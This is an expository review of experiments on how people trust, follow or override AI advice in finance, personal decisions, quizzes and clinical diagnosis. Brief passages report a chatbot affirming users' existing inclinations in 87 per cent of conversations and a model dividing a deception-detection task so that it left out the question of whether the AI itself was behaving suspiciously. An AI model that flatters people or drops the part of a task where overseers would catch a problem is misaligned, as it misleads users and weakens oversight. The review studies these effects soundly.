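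Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found high trust but no visible effect on decisions. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how to split any winnings between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice.

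Participants rated the AI far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and rated its advice more convincing by almost as much. Their donations did not differ significantly:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

This does not show that people ignored the AI. When AI and human advisers suggested an amount, their averages were almost the same, £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from people, so the advice gave little reason for donations to differ. The AI also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with people can get high ratings without changing their decisions. When Maier and colleagues asked the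 model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but it did not press that view on the people it advised.

The result is also imprecise. Based on the averages and their margins of error, the AI could have done anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. No split of the money is objectively correct, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone decided better. It does show that ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for recording what people decide.

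### Personal advice and its results

Many people say they act on AI advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

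In the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of seeking personal advice than the headline figure, but it is still hard to interpret because the chatbot made more suggestions in the conversations about problems, so people had more to follow. Both groups' figures also include people who would have done the same thing anyway, so they do not measure uptake.

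Luettgau and colleagues also randomised whether the model had personal details about the participant. The share of participants who reported following its advice was 77.7 per cent when it had these details and 73.6 per cent when it did not. The difference is small, but it is relevant to Qin and colleagues' second condition, because an AI system that has personal details about someone may seem less impersonal.

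The stakes made no clear difference to whether people reported following the advice. An automated grader rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the action would be, and more than 60 per cent of people reported following even the advice it classed as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues interpret this as people failing to adjust their reliance to the risk. Another possible explanation is that people with serious problems had thought harder about what to ask. Few of the problems were grave, and the researchers used a filter to remove the rare harmful replies before participants saw them.

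Acting on the advice brought no lasting benefit that the trial could detect. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but after two to three weeks the groups did not differ. Those who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may have been more ready to make changes in their lives. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than talking to a friend or to nobody. It does show a difference between the last two levels of adoption, acting on advice and benefiting from it, since many people reported acting on the advice about their problem but their group ended up no better off than the hobbies group.

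### Following advice that is wrong

If people readily follow AI advice, they will also act on its errors. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two imaginary index funds, which are investments that track a whole market. One fund was always the better choice because it was cheaper at every level of saving, and participants earned more if they chose well (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

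A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers, whom the researchers paid to promote a fund, shifted people's choices in the same directions but by less. Presenting the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

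On those figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 60 per cent of the time to leave people no worse off than without it. Participants could have caught the error by working through the fees to find the cheaper fund. They followed the advice much more readily than people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where average uptake of correct advice was 34 per cent. The unfamiliar task and the chatbot's ability to argue its case may both have made them more willing to follow it.

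Wrong AI advice can also lead people to give an answer when they would otherwise admit they don't know. In 2026 experiments by the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and colleagues, people with access to an AI system's wrong answers almost stopped saying "I don't know". The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI gets wrong, so the experiments don't estimate how often people would meet wrong answers in ordinary use.

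An organisation that measures only uptake, meaning how often staff change their minds, would miss this kind of harm, because someone who doesn't know the answer has no initial view to change. She might have asked a colleague or looked the matter up, but the AI's answer removes her reason to do so.

People respond to some signs of quality in AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Adoption rates were low when the justification was poor. This response protects people against errors that come with poor reasons, but it would not protect them against a bad recommendation that the system argues for fluently.

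### Judging AI by human standards

To tell good advice from bad, people need some idea of which tasks an AI system does well. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people base this idea on their experience of other people. A person who cannot do simple arithmetic probably cannot do calculus either, so failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability in a person. But an AI system may fail an easy task and still do well on a hard one. The paper uses the term **human projection** for the habit of expecting AI abilities to follow the human pattern.

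One experiment used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, answered 82 per cent correctly, and the average person 67 per cent. The problems people found hard were no harder for the model, but participants predicted that it would do worse on them. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail a problem people find easy, and raised them more after seeing it solve one people find hard.

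A second experiment checked whether practice would correct the mistake. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people and half were hard:

| Type of problem | Human success rate | AI success rate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% | Human |
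| Hard for people | 23% | 66% | AI |

Participants then assigned ten further problems of each type. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a human manner, 34 per cent of participants used it for everything, compared with 15 per cent when the same system was presented as an impersonal "black box". The share who made the best choice for both types was also higher with the "black box", at 73 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

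Using the AI for everything would give about 13.2 correct answers in 20, a little below the 14.4 for the best division of work and well above the 10.1 for using humans throughout. But the experiment qualifies the earlier finding that people learn an AI system's accuracy when they see the correct answers, because they can learn that it is good overall and still misjudge where it is good. The participants were also delegating work rather than taking advice. With only 59 people in one group and 58 in the other, the size of the difference is uncertain.

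In a field experiment, projection made people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers that Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had given to real users. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger because a person might make the first mistake.

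After the stranger kind of error, 39 per cent of parents chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent after the more human kind. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned it down were judging it on poor evidence.

Projection offers another way to reconcile aversion and appreciation, since it can make people expect too much or too little of AI depending on which successes and failures they see. When Dreyfuss and Raux model a technology that improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then leads people to use AI even for tasks that humans do better. If the model is right, a flat stretch in the data could come before a jump in reliance, which matters for the plateau claim.

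### When the AI gives no advice

People may also tire of advice, even when it is sound. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied **abstention**, in which an AI system sometimes declines to answer. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. The AI advised one group every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation that differed from their first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

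The effect depended on how expert people thought they were:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Did not | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Self-rated experts made up about a quarter of the sample, so the two effects roughly cancel out and the average alone would show almost no effect. The fall among the other participants was too small to rule out chance. Participants' confidence predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before advice did not.

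Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' willingness to take advice. Among experts who always received advice, the acceptance rate when their first answer was wrong fell from 56.7 per cent before the two groups' treatment diverged to 41.4 per cent afterwards. Among those whose AI abstained, it rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. The advice was never wrong, so the decline in the first group cannot be a reaction to errors.

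Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing the AI's view against their own. Experts whose AI abstained reported less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But in the researchers' analysis, the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gap in acceptance, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The decline matters for the ceiling formula, in which uptake stays the same however much advice a person receives. If confident professionals behave like these participants, more frequent advice could lower their uptake and cancel some of the gain from better software. Only 115 participants counted as experts, though, and none had to show a qualification. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would try to withhold its least useful advice. Because every recommendation was sound, the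 experiment could not show whether abstention makes people better at rejecting bad advice.

### Small stakes and one-off tasks

In almost all these experiments, participants earn small bonuses for decisions that affect only themselves. Participants don't have to explain their choices to a manager or face a patient's family, and the experiments were not designed to test how advice shifts blame. So even if participants adjust their answers as much towards AI advice as towards human advice, the same may not be true of a doctor who must sign the medical record.

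Comparisons between human and AI advisers also depend on people noticing and believing the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which a note saying that AI had written a nutrition text made no meaningful difference to how readers rated it. Only about 42 per cent of those who saw the labelled version recalled any mention of a source. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only 64 per cent of the participants who chatted with a person believed they were chatting with a person. The main results held when the researchers looked only at those who believed it, but researchers who don't check may conclude that people don't care whether advice comes from AI when they didn't notice the label.

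*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out that most studies of aversion and appreciation also record a single decision. In the first of its five experiments, participants who had gained experience of a task advised others to take the option that is better most of the time, even when it is worse on average. Someone with that habit could come to rely on an AI system that is usually slightly better than a colleague but occasionally disastrous, and a single trial would rarely reveal this reliance. Some studies are longer. Musso and Kappes (2023), for instance, ran investment games of 32 and 26 rounds with AI or human advice, but these are still short compared with months of using the same software at work.

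Investors using their own money appear much more selective than participants in online experiments. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations in 2024 between customers and an AI investment adviser. The customers put money into about 10 per cent of the 4,535 recommended portfolios. That figure is not comparable with uptake, because customers could ask for several portfolios out of curiosity.

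The portfolios customers chose later earned less for the risk involved than the ones they passed over. The more customers steered the conversation with the AI, the worse its recommendations became, and the last portfolio in a long exchange did worse than the first. These are associations over at most two quarters, and the customers who intervened most may have differed in other ways. But many of these customers may have done better with the AI's first suggestion than with the one they helped to shape.

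## Experiments comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone

To find out whether people waste good AI advice, a researcher has to score people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's advice on the same task, but few do. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the published experiments on generative AI and got 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between people working with AI and people working without it) from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. There is therefore much more evidence that AI helps people than evidence on how far people with AI fall short of the AI alone.

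### Better than people alone, worse than the best performer

The experiments measured outcomes ranging from diagnostic accuracy to writing quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, conventionally a medium-sized effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

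The same researchers had found this pattern in a 2024 analysis. Its published version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, mostly on older systems such as image classifiers. The two analyses share almost no experiments.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, *g* (95% interval) | 2026 analysis, *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
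| People with AI against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals in the table overlap too much to show that people gained less from AI and wasted more as it improved, and the tasks, participants and kinds of AI all changed between the two analyses. The figures do make it unlikely that the shortfall was peculiar to older software and would disappear once AI could explain itself in conversation.

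Both 2026 averages may be somewhat too large. Smaller experiments reported bigger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Excluding 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. A second AI system rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the human checks were small. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular clinic or office.

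People gained more from AI on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them than on tasks where they outperformed it. This is the strongest evidence against a simple plateau, because if AI stopped being useful to people once it outperformed them, the gains should have been no larger on the tasks where it was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when the people were stronger, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two results use different benchmarks. In the ceiling formula, software that is right 60 per cent of the time raises the dermatologist's accuracy from 70 to 70.5 per cent, which is better than either achieves alone. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time improves her accuracy far more, but she is still less accurate than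 the software.

Some of the larger gains may come from people being worse at the task rather than from the AI being better, though. People who are bad at a task have more mistakes to correct. In the same formula, software with 80 per cent accuracy adds about 5 points for someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and almost 12 for someone who is right half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, so the people varied as well as the AI. They call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for making many of them.

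### How overrides use up the AI's lead

People who get AI advice on yes-or-no questions beat the AI only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they override it. Their final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of all cases in which they override it and are right, minus the share in which they override it and are wrong, so they fall behind when most of their overrides are wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this rule for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

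The rule becomes harder to satisfy as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a dermatologist who overrides it in more than 4 per cent will be wrong more often than the software, however skilled she is.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials. Those overrides were wrong in 20.8 per cent of all trials and right in 9.7 per cent, so participants were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

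Berger and colleagues found a milder version across their ten datasets, which hold more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. In every 100 cases, it correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and incorrectly in about 13. When they disagreed with the AI, people rejected 80 per cent of its wrong advice but also 66 per cent of its right advice, which works out at roughly 10 good overrides and 14 bad ones per 100 cases.

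To separate poor judgement from plain reluctance, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Right advice is the signal. One number, *d′*, measures discrimination, and the other, *c*, measures how inclined people are to reject advice of either kind. Both come from the acceptance rates, after a function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the average rates, 34 per cent for right advice and 20 per cent for wrong advice, the calculation is:

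*d′* = *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.34) + *z*(0.20)] = 0.63

A *d′* of zero would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so 0.43 is better than guessing but weak. A *c* above zero means that people leaned towards rejecting advice. Without that leaning, people with the same *d′* would accept about 59 per cent of right advice and 41 per cent of wrong advice, and settle about 20 of the 34 disagreements correctly instead of 17 or 18.

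The averages combine tasks with quite different problems. In the hotel-review task, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. People needed only to accept more of its advice. In a task on classifying book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent, and people had almost no tendency to accept too much or too little advice. Accepting more would not have helped them much, and they could have improved much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. An organisation that doesn't know which problem it has could easily choose the wrong remedy.

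### Asking a second person

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, instead of giving the person the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

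The gain comes from the disagreements. The table applies the average rates to the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, which gives a slightly smaller gain than the researchers' direct estimate.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
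| Second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |

On these averages, having a second person break the tie is no more accurate than always siding with the AI. The tie-break is therefore most attractive where an organisation wants or needs a person to approve every decision. An organisation that is free to delegate decisions to the AI could get about the same accuracy without paying for a second opinion.

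The second opinion takes up another person's time, and between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed one, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for these cases, since juniors and the AI could settle the rest. The weakest third of participants gained the most, doing 8 points better under the tie-break than with advice, compared with 1.9 points for the strongest third. But the method depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In three of the hotel-review comparisons, AI advice that came with explanations or information about its accuracy worked better than the tie-break, because people's own judgements were nearly random and a second one added very little.

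The researchers paired judgements that people had already made without AI and calculated what the rule would have produced, so nobody in these datasets broke a tie. A real tie-breaker would probably know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and might side with the colleague out of loyalty or with the machine out of caution.

The tie-break also limits accuracy, because even with flawless AI it fails whenever both people are wrong. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 9 per cent of cases, so accuracy cannot exceed 91 per cent. The dermatologist reaches 80 per cent with flawless advice at average uptake, and the difference is evidence that the limit depends on how an organisation arranges the work.

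### Does reliance rise as AI becomes more accurate?

The plateau claim depends on whether people follow AI more as it improves, but few experiments test this by varying accuracy. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) gave 36 people a fraud-detection task, first without help and then with a system that highlighted important information and suggested an answer. They told some participants that the system was 100 per cent reliable, told others 90 or 80 per cent, and gave the rest no figure.

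Only participants who believed the system was perfect followed it consistently. Their median score rose to 100 per cent and they took half as long to decide. In every other group, people using the system scored below the system's own reliability. The response did not plateau, since the largest increase came at the very top of the scale. The result is still discouraging, because no real product is guaranteed to be perfect and the experiment does not show what people would do at 99 per cent. It is also only a rough guide, because it had so few participants across four groups.

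A larger experiment found that people do respond to ordinary improvements in an aid's reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 193 people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles, and it was right 65 per cent of the time for some participants and 90 per cent for others. Participants with the more reliable aid decided faster and more accurately, and trusted it more.

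Participants in that experiment used the same aid throughout and found out after every mission whether it had been right, so they could learn its accuracy from experience. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that, in a shape-sorting task, reliability had less effect on performance when researchers mixed reliable and unreliable aids at random than when they kept them in separate blocks. A hospital whose software is excellent on one kind of scan and mediocre on another may be closer to the mixed version. Neither experiment compared three levels of accuracy, so neither can show whether the gains taper off.

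Campagner and colleagues re-analysed seven sets of medical data, which allow a rougher check. In each set, clinicians diagnosed recorded cases, saw an AI system's answer and decided again. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts, and the rows are ordered from the least to the most accurate AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
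|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |

Uptake does not rise with the AI's accuracy. The doctors who read knee scans accepted 16 per cent of correct advice from a system that was 80 per cent accurate, while those looking for colorectal lesions accepted 77 per cent from a less accurate one. But the AI systems differ by only 13 percentage points in accuracy, five of the seven were simulated, and different doctors did different tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model by Wickens and colleagues in which people's dependence on an aid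 varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how much of the aid's reasoning they can see, and whether it recommends an action. Any of the last three could outweigh a small difference in accuracy.

Doctors working with AI did better than either alone in three of the seven tasks, and in all three the doctors had been slightly better than the AI to begin with. In the other four, doctors rejected between 85 and 91 per cent of the AI's wrong advice, but they fell behind because they also rejected between 59 and 84 per cent of its correct advice. Campagner and colleagues attribute these four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system makes people less willing to correct it. Their own figures suggest otherwise, since the doctors were still correcting the AI, and warning them about complacency would be the wrong response.

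Uptake can be much higher than in most of these datasets. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions switched to a right answer from AI 68 per cent of the time, about twice the average that Berger and colleagues found. The AI models were newer, but quiz teams can also often recognise a right answer once they see it, unlike a doctor looking at an ambiguous scan. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of better AI from that of easier checking.

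People resist reliable AI systems, but it is less clear why. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on work by the psychologists Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey and offers three reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate AI even after seeing figures on its accuracy, and they trust human judgement more.

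The first reason implies that making people responsible for a decision is enough to lower their uptake of AI advice, but none of the experiments described here varied responsibility. The second is consistent with Starke and Baber's results, in which participants did worse than the system even though they knew it was right 90 per cent of the time. The third is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which AI advice influenced people at least as much as the same kind of advice from humans.

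### Remedies that make people follow AI more often

Explanations are the remedy that researchers have tested most, and they improve performance only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks in which some people saw only the AI's answer and others also saw an explanation of it. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.05 in the studies least open to bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those most open to bias. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so nearly all of the benefit came from the advice. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the factors behind the answer, gave similar examples or described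 what would have changed the result.

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI explained itself. However, they compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiments, which is the better test. Haag's studies mostly used older techniques, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, so they are weaker evidence about models that can argue for their advice in prose.

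The used-car experiment included written explanations from a language model. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped participants spot the AI's errors.

Agreement between sources has a similar effect. Participants in the same experiment followed the AI more when they could see that its separate readings of the photographs and the specifications matched, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that matching readings were no more likely to be right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams adopted a right answer 82 per cent of the time when two AI systems both gave it, and 45 per cent when the systems disagreed and one was right. When both gave the same wrong answer, more than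 10 per cent of teams that had started with the right one abandoned it, compared with 1.7 per cent overall. Teams also relied on surface features such as quotations, rather than on the features that predicted whether an AI answer was right, such as whether the system had understood the question.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the AI's two most likely answers instead of one, so that they had to choose. The experiment used 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was unsure. Members of the public got 28.4 per cent right alone and 38.3 per cent with the two answers, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People tended to favour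 the first answer even when the second was right.

In Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle task, showing more of the aid's calculations also reduced only one kind of error. It stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable aid, but did not make them less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one.

Remedies like these help when the AI is more accurate than the person, but people who only become more willing to agree with it can at best match its accuracy. If they do, the organisation is paying them to approve decisions it could have delegated to the AI.

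### Remedies that could help people tell good advice from bad

To do better than the AI, people have to learn when it is wrong, but most experiments give them no chance to. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only ten studies told participants the right answers.

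People working with AI tended to beat the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations when they got both explanations and feedback. When they got explanations without feedback, they fell short of that benchmark by 0.31. Explanations may only be useful to people who can check whether advice with similar reasoning turned out to be right. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

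The positive result is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study had assigned feedback at random, and those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The paper's title called human learning "crucial" before publication, but the published title is the more cautious *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The published version calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

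It is also uncertain whether feedback teaches people to tell good advice from bad. In three studies with data on each decision, participants learned to agree more with an AI system that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals about it. Agreeing more would bring their accuracy closer to the AI's, but not above it. If the positive figure of 0.30 held up in a randomised experiment, it would be much stronger evidence that people had learned which advice to reject.

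When people and AI do different parts of the work, people don't have to judge the AI's advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that divided the work had larger gains over people alone than experiments that didn't, and the combination also did better relative to the stronger of people alone and AI alone. As with explanations, this is a comparison between experiments. Researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

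Xu and colleagues had a model break each question into parts, answer them, and pass the parts it was unsure about to people before assembling a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search. It fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on tasks that involved detecting deception. In one of those tasks, the model divided a conversation into sub-questions about gardening and included none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. There were few questions of each type, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the gardening example suggests that when an AI divides up the work, it can leave out the one part where a person would have noticed a problem.

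A simpler way to divide the work is to give each whole question to either people or the AI. Xu and colleagues tested rules that used the AI's answer unless its confidence was low, or lower than people's. On 952 questions, the AI alone got 68.9 per cent right and the best rule got 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have got almost 78 per cent.

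The rules failed to find those questions because the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This is also a problem for In-Mind's suggestion that AI should label its advice as low, medium or high confidence, since the labels can only help people tell good advice from bad if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. The participants were untrained members of the public. Experts might have been right on more of the questions that the model missed, but someone would still have to identify those questions before knowing the answers.

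## Clinical trials with doctors and patients

Medicine has the strongest experiments on expert decision-makers. Researchers randomly assign working doctors to decide with or without AI, and graders score the answers without knowing which doctors had used AI. Most of these trials use vignettes (written summaries of a patient's case), but a few follow real patients.

### Three trials of doctors with a chatbot

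The best-known trial, now mostly of historical interest, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer, so a physician could reach the right diagnosis and still lose marks for weak reasoning.

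Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the cases. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, but that estimate comes from three runs through six cases and has a wide interval, from 2 to 30 points.

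A follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, began one day later but had a different result. Its 92 physicians received the facts of each case in stages and answered questions about managing the patient, such as which test to order or whether to treat immediately. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent and those without it scored 35.7 per cent, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent, about the same as the physicians who used it, although the comparison is too imprecise to show that they were equal.

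Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time reduces their advantage to 5.4 points, and adjusting for the length of their answers reduces it to 3.7. Graders gave marks for correct points and took none away for wrong ones, which favours long answers. In a separate check, the graders found potential for severe harm in 7.7 per cent of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5 per cent of those written without it.

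The two trials' results may not conflict, since the second trial's benefit of 6.5 points is within the first trial's confidence interval. If the difference is real, better AI cannot explain it, because both trials used the same model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that it could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the chatbot. For example, a doctor can add a chatbot's suggestion to a management plan without removing anything, but she has to abandon her own diagnosis to accept a different one.

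In a third trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) changed how doctors and the AI worked together. They used the same vignettes and scoring scheme as the 2023 trial, but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where the two differed and comment on each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 answered before seeing it.

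Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI answered first and 82 per cent when it answered second, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

The 43 clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 75 per cent on their first attempt. They knew they would have another attempt, so they may not have tried as hard on the first. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise to 82 per cent after seeing the analysis may have come from simply thinking again. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, rose in 52 cases after the AI's second opinion and fell in 12.

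### Distrust, prompting or workflow

Goh and colleagues did not record physicians' opinions before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can calculate how much of its correct advice the physicians rejected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the usual explanations for the disappointing result, including poor prompts and dismissal of correct suggestions, are untested. Later trials make some of these explanations more likely than others.

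Chat logs survive for 22 of the 25 physicians who had access to the chatbot, and all 22 used it. They may still have distrusted its answers, but clinicians in the third trial improved substantially after seeing the AI's analysis, which counts against this. However, only 16 per cent of participants in the 2023 trial used language models weekly, compared with 39 per cent in the third, so distrust may have been more common in 2023.

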